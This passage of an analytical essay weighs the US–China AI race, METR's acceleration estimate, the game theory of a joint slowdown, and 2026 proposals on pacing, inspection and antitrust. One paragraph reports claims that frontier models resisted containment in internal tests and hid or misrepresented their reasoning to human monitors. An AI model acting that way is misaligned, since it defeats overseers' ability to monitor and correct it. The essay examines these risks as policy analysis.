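The gap could take several years to settle at these values. In the second row the lead in months doesn't change, but each month contains twice as much progress. In the last row the leader might be keeping its best models private, which leaves rivals less to copy.

There is now some evidence about how fast the leader is improving its models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes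 perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

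1. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Since AI hasn't made training compute grow faster, the algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires the square of that in labour, or roughly four to nine times as much.
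3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Her second step suggests that the lead might widen because, as AI makes research labour plentiful, chips become the scarce input, and the United States has more of them. If Chinese developers had equally good AI researchers but only a seventh as much compute for experiments, in line with America's overall advantage, they would make discoveries at about 38 percent (the square root of one-seventh) of the American pace.

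Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting advantage. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and each further improvement in a model has usually required several times as much compute. They expect hardware and electricity to become the ultimate limits, and China is building power stations faster than the United States. Chhabra says China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase. Arbel and Tokson write that this exceeded the capacity of the entire US grid, but it was closer to a third of it. The extra electricity will help China's AI developers only if they have enough chips to use it.

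METR's estimate is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's rivals are falling behind. It covers only one company, so DeepSeek or Moonshot could be accelerating too. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The drop doesn't necessarily mean other developers are accelerating less, because METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to the tests. METR is also uncertain how well scores on the benchmark, which consists of tasks with clear answers, predict broader abilities.

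Public comparisons may miss a widening gap. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could argue that Anthropic had one sudden jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration appears only when its internal models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals and haven't leaked yet.

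### When the leader can't control what it builds

The possibility that a small lead could become decisive also makes the race more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then ask what rational governments would do.

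A country that expected its rival to gain such power would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. It might hold off if it could steal enough research to keep up, but then the leader would have no decisive lead. So if the leader's security is poor, it loses its advantage, and if its security is excellent, it may provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and none of them helps the case for racing:

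- **The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case it isn't racing either, and there is no need to beat it.
- **The leader hides its progress.** This would be hard, because a rival can watch energy use, construction and supply chains.
- **The rival thinks it might win.** Then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

If progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger in time to attack the project, spy on it, or keep rough military parity by building their own systems. A decisive lead therefore requires an extremely rapid jump in capability. That jump would leave researchers the least time to develop new ways to control the system, and any system they lost control of would be stronger than the world's armies. Even if researchers kept control, a company, project leader or security agency would hold as much power over other Americans as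 over China. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a successful coup far more likely.

Their argument addresses people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Someone who wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons can reject that assumption, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But that person can't then cite decisive victory as the reason a month's delay would be intolerable.

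Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might build a system it considers very dangerous. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it held back, there would be a 20 percent chance that China built one, which the United States would consider as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China kept control. Building would then be the better choice for the United States, because it carries the lower risk of disaster.

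The answer depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, the United States should hold back whenever it considers loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that. The United States should also hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent.

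More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources also said that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers say that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for human monitors. One researcher expects that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

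The sources are anonymous. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Neither company denied that there is a problem in the responses Mills reports.

If the employees are right, part of America's lead consists of models that American companies can't safely use. More models of this kind would increase the lead without making the country safer. Being first could still help if American developers were more careful than Chinese ones and used their extra time to solve the problem, but they would have to become willing to give up some of the lead.

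Some of Mills's sources suggest keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. That would leave rivals less to copy and could lengthen the lead considerably, as in the last row of the table. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding the models would also give a few employees unusual power, one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe.

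### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage, for example with cyberattacks. If each great power knows that others will disable any project that threatens to dominate them, none has much reason to start one. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist and how governments could keep it stable, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

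If they are right, a country can't count on turning a lead into dominance, because its rivals would intervene first. A moderate lead might still bring commercial benefits and time for safety work. But the closer a country came to the decisive advantage that some advocates of racing want, the more likely its rivals would be to attack its data centres.

It is less clear that this kind of deterrence would be stable. A nuclear missile launch leaves no doubt that an attack has begun, but a company's research can speed up gradually without crossing an obvious line. Rivals would have to guess how advanced its internal models were, and they might strike too early or too late. A crisis over AI could also make other conflicts worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

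### Would regulating American developers slow China?

If Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, rules that slow American research should slow Chinese research too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a comparison of the United States to a speedboat and China to the water-skier it pulls, who has to slow down when the boat does. It also cites Matt Sheehan's explanation that China relies on distillation because it has only about a tenth of America's computing power.

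In the invented example, the comparison to a water-skier works well for a moderate slowdown. If the leader slows by 20 percent, the follower, China, eventually slows by the same amount, and the lead shrinks from five months to just under four. If the leader stops altogether, China slows to half speed as it runs out of things to copy, but it still overtakes after about seven months because it can also make progress on its own.

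Its power is hard to judge from the size of the lead. The formula also gives a five-month lead if the follower's own research runs at 90 percent of the leader's pace and only 2 percent of the gap leaks each month. In that case, slowing the leader by 20 percent would let the follower overtake in about three years. To tell which case is closer to the truth, the US government would have to know how much of China's progress is borrowed. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on the practice.

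Copying also has limits. *O1 Replication Journey* warns that a distilled model can't truly surpass its teacher, and the *International AI Safety Report* says that distillation can't directly advance the frontier. But the top Chinese developers also do original research, so these limits wouldn't necessarily stop them from taking the lead.

The effect on China also depends on the kind of rule. Requiring a wait before release delays copying without stopping American research, and requiring better security could lengthen the lead. Suppose stopping thieves and fraudulent accounts slowed American research by 2 percent but reduced the monthly leak by a fifth. The lead would grow from five months to about six in the first version of the example, and stay at about five in the version where China does most of its own research.

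## Could a joint slowdown hold?

A country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. If its rival slows just as much, neither gains on the other, and both can use the extra time for safety work. Whether an agreement to slow down together would last depends on what each side could gain by breaking it.

### How danger changes the game

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 6. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend more and share the rewards. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each rival therefore gains 4 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does (10 instead of 6, or 4 instead of 0). So both race and get 4, although both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies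 the term to American AI companies.

That game leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each side's payoff by 20, and has a 30 percent chance of happening if one side races and a 40 percent chance if both do. Each side's average loss is then 6 if one side races and 8 if both do. The table shows our average payoff with no risk of catastrophe, with these risks, and with lower ones.

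| | No catastrophe | 30% risk from one racer, 40% from two | 15% risk from one racer, 25% from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| We race alone | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| We slow alone | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Both race | 4 | −4 | −1 |

With the 30 and 40 percent risks, each side does best by copying the other. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement the other keeps, because racing alone brings 4 and slowing together brings 6. But a side that slows while its rival races gets the worst result in the table. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. With these numbers, a side should slow if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to slow.

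Racing adds 4 to a side's payoff and a catastrophe subtracts 20, so racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 20 percentage points. Starting a race raises that chance by 30 points, which is too much, but joining a rival who is already racing raises it by only 10. If the risk from a lone racer falls below 20 percent, and a second racer still adds 10 points, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. For example, if the risk is 15 percent with one racer and 25 percent with two, both sides race and each has an expected payoff of −1.

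If joining the race added more than 20 points while starting it added less, each side would want to race only if the other held back. A public vow never to slow down makes sense in that game because it may persuade the rival to hold back, but in a stag hunt it is self-defeating because it persuades the rival to race.

If Washington thinks one country racing alone creates a 30 percent risk and Beijing puts that risk at 15 percent, Beijing will race, and Washington will race because it expects Beijing to. Test results that raised Beijing's estimate could then do more to secure an agreement than a signed promise.

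Inspections can make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side starts racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. With risks of 15 and 25 percent, a side gets 6 for keeping the agreement, 7 for cheating unnoticed, and −1 for cheating and being caught. Cheating is then worse on average than keeping the agreement if inspectors have more than a one-in-eight chance of catching it. In the game without a catastrophe, they would need a chance of more than two in three. So the more dangerous both sides believe racing is, the less reliable the inspections have to be.

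Agreements get harder as the number of rivals grows. If each of four other companies is independently 90 percent likely to slow, the chance that all four do is 66 percent. With nine other companies it is 39 percent, which is too low if one company racing ahead is enough to create most of the danger. Governments can help by binding all their companies by law, so that only two governments, rather than a dozen companies, have to trust each other.

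### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful AI developers would be during a race. Each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the teams.

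More teams and more enmity can make a disaster likelier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were more surprised to find that knowledge can do so too. Suppose there are two bitter rivals, for whom *e* is 1, and skill varies twice as widely as safety. Working through the model gives these average risks:

| What the teams know | Chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% |
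| Only their own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race has less reason to cut safety, because the difference in skill will probably decide the race anyway. If two teams know they are close, the one behind knows how much safety it must give up to overtake, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. With full information, the leader's safety level is its lead in skill divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, as between bitter rivals, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

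This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. When OpenAI published its internal measurements of training progress in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him and thanks OpenAI for publishing the measurements despite this disadvantage.

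But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of openness, which is that each side can see whether the other is slowing, as a stag hunt requires. A good inspection would confirm that a rival is keeping the agreement without revealing how advanced its AI systems are. METR's redacted report on Anthropic comes fairly close to such an inspection.

In her 2023 Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace compares AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by walking gently, but someone might sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than a rival who might otherwise go first. The sprinter may drown along with everyone else, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gets the prize. Grace says the best choice depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to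 come second and how others will respond. These factors determine whether the developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the extra time is for

A joint slowdown is only worthwhile if people use the time well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, made a case for restraint in *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), arguing that safety depends on how fast people learn to build AI safely, how well they can judge the risk of the next step, and whether they can hold back when that step is too dangerous. If safety research falls behind and tests reveal a danger, holding back is the only protection left.

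In another 2025 essay, *AI for AI Safety*, Carlsmith adds that some moments are better for slowing down than others. He hopes for a period when AI can do a lot of safety research but can't yet overpower people. If AI made safety researchers five times as productive, for example, a six-month delay at that point would yield two and a half years of work at the old rate. Researchers would still need ways to check the work of AI they don't fully trust.

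Amodei gives a similar reason for changing his mind about timing. He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

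### The proposals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. The call came in a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute (Quartz, 2026). They thought AI might be approaching the point where it could design its own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

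*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out what Anthropic would require for a pause. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic described its position as a stag hunt, in which it would slow if it could trust the others to do the same.

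In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later if they have to.

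Others wanted much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify.

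Pachocki had also become more worried. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

On September 12 Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

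1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI can advance unchecked, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

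Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay.

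Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

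In January, Amodei had written that nobody could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. He still opposes a pause, but a speed limit would require less of them. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If that is right, a country that slows while its rival cheats also loses less. In the stag hunt above, improving the result of slowing alone from −6 to −5 would reduce how confident each side must be that the other will slow, from 50 percent to 33 percent.

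### Limits on capability

OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thinks the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

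His criticism is fair unless somebody defines the thresholds and the safeguards. Pachocki offered a way to define the thresholds. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model might have a perplexity of 8. Developers could agree, for example, not to go below 8 until their monitoring of the models met a particular standard.

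The parties to a slowdown would have to measure perplexity on the same text and make sure that nobody had trained on it. Even then, a limit on perplexity would cover only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it measures a model after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

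Kaplan objects that the measure therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit could keep making its model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Combining perplexity with tests of what the finished model can do would partly solve this problem. Both companies seem willing to work on this. Two competitors publishing figures they normally keep secret is better evidence of cooperation than their earlier statements of support.

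### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Each country could check much of the other's compliance from outside, similar to how the Cold War powers used satellites to count missile silos.

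Such a limit would leave existing data centres free to train new models. President Biden's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 32,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ in about 90 days, using roughly 45 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site could do it in about four days. An inspector who measured only electricity use would struggle to tell those four days of training from ordinary work for customers.

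Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. If two countries froze the compute they used for training but algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, as in the normal year that Anthropic's safety policy describes, growth would be threefold a year instead of ninefold. The freeze would slow progress without stopping it, and one normal year's progress would take two years.

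Inspectors have to go inside AI companies to find out what the chips are doing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that inspectors could monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

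Inspectors could use a figure like that to enforce a speed limit on self-improvement. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and deciding which work AI "led" takes judgement, so a company under pressure could count the same project differently. Outside evaluators would need to see the underlying records and talk to employees, and even then they might disagree.

An evaluator also can't stop researchers from having ideas. Someone who finds a more efficient way to train models can describe it in a few pages, and a company could run experiments during a slowdown and save the results for later. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could keep improving its models while calling the work safety research. A slowdown between countries would also face the problem of secret government projects, since neither the United States nor China is likely to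 let the other's inspectors into military data centres.

Governments could make hidden projects harder by tracking chips. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the Chip Security bill, which would require exported American chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help find smuggled chips, but not those that China makes itself. It therefore looks possible to check a limit on large training runs at known sites, but not a ban on discovering better algorithms.

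### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told him that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

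Washington wanted to use talks planned for mid-September to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft, and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

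Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House then announced a regular dialogue, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. Statements from both governments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

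Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue would therefore go beyond emergency calls to subjects on Amodei's harder list. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

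None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still help by giving each side a low-risk way to test whether the other reports honestly. If China promptly reports a serious accident at one of its companies, Washington has some reason to believe its later reports. If Washington learns of the accident from spies instead, it has some reason to doubt China's later reports.

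TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported on September 14 that China was calling the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic". Amodei made that reading easier by combining cooperation on safety with continued export controls. To Beijing, this can look like an offer to stop the race while the United States is ahead and keep China short of chips.

An equal slowdown wouldn't necessarily favour the United States, though. If both countries in the earlier invented example halved the speed of their own research, China would still be five months behind, but the gap in capability would eventually halve.

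The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an equal limit. If both stopped adding data centres, the United States would keep its large advantage in compute. If both accepted the same maximum, China could keep building for years while the United States could not. The naval powers had a similar argument in 1922, and their treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan resented the ratio and withdrew from the treaty in the 1930s.

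### Cheating

Sceptics point out that a country could sign an agreement and secretly continue developing AI, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Inspectors might miss a secret AI project for some time. How much that would matter depends on how long the project stayed hidden and how much faster it progressed than the work of countries that complied.

Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed, and China secretly goes back to full speed. If the United States finds out after three months, it has lost a month and a half of progress relative to China. That is half of a three-month lead and a sixth of a nine-month one. American companies would still have their chips and researchers, so they could return to full speed quickly. If the cheating lasted a year, the United States would lose six months, enough to erase its lead by most estimates. A country that is ahead can therefore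 risk an agreement with imperfect inspections, provided it reviews the evidence often and is ready to return to full speed.

Full speed matters more if AI is accelerating AI research. A secret project might then gain more in its last month than in all the earlier months combined, and three months of cheating could put the others much more than a month and a half behind. This is an argument for starting an agreement before AI does most of the research, when cheats would gain ground more slowly.

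### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle even if they trust one another. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but Felstead explains that they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Courts could see an agreement to stop developing and releasing models as a limit on output. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

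Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, much higher if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor. Commitments, notifications and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

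A safety defence might not work. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. But the Court was more flexible in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which Felstead quotes for the strict rule on output. There, the Court still weighed the harms and benefits, because sports teams have to cooperate to some extent to have a product at all. AI companies could argue that the risk of catastrophe makes their industry different too, though their lawyers may not want to test this in court.

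Pachocki's proposal reduces the legal risk because each company could adopt the limits on its own, but a company could also drop them on its own. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a less drastic law modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block those that presented unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. The law would bind every American developer without requiring an agreement between them.

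### Who benefits from slowing down

Felstead doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. Competitors that are allowed to meet to discuss safety can also divide up a market, and Dave Karpf, a political scientist, is suspicious of the industry's proposals for this reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

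In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the share sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. A critical report from an evaluator like METR may embarrass a company or alarm its investors, but the evaluator can't fine the company or make it stop.

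A slowdown's design would determine whether it protected the leading companies. If every company had to improve its models at the same reduced rate, today's leader would stay ahead indefinitely. A fixed limit on capability would let competitors catch up while the leader waited at the limit. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a fixed limit, although competition for the lead would resume with each new threshold. Expensive safeguards would favour large companies under either design.

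A fixed limit would therefore be the easiest kind for rivals to trust, but the hardest for whoever is ahead to accept. It would also give Chinese companies time to catch up, so American politicians would probably oppose it unless China accepted it too.
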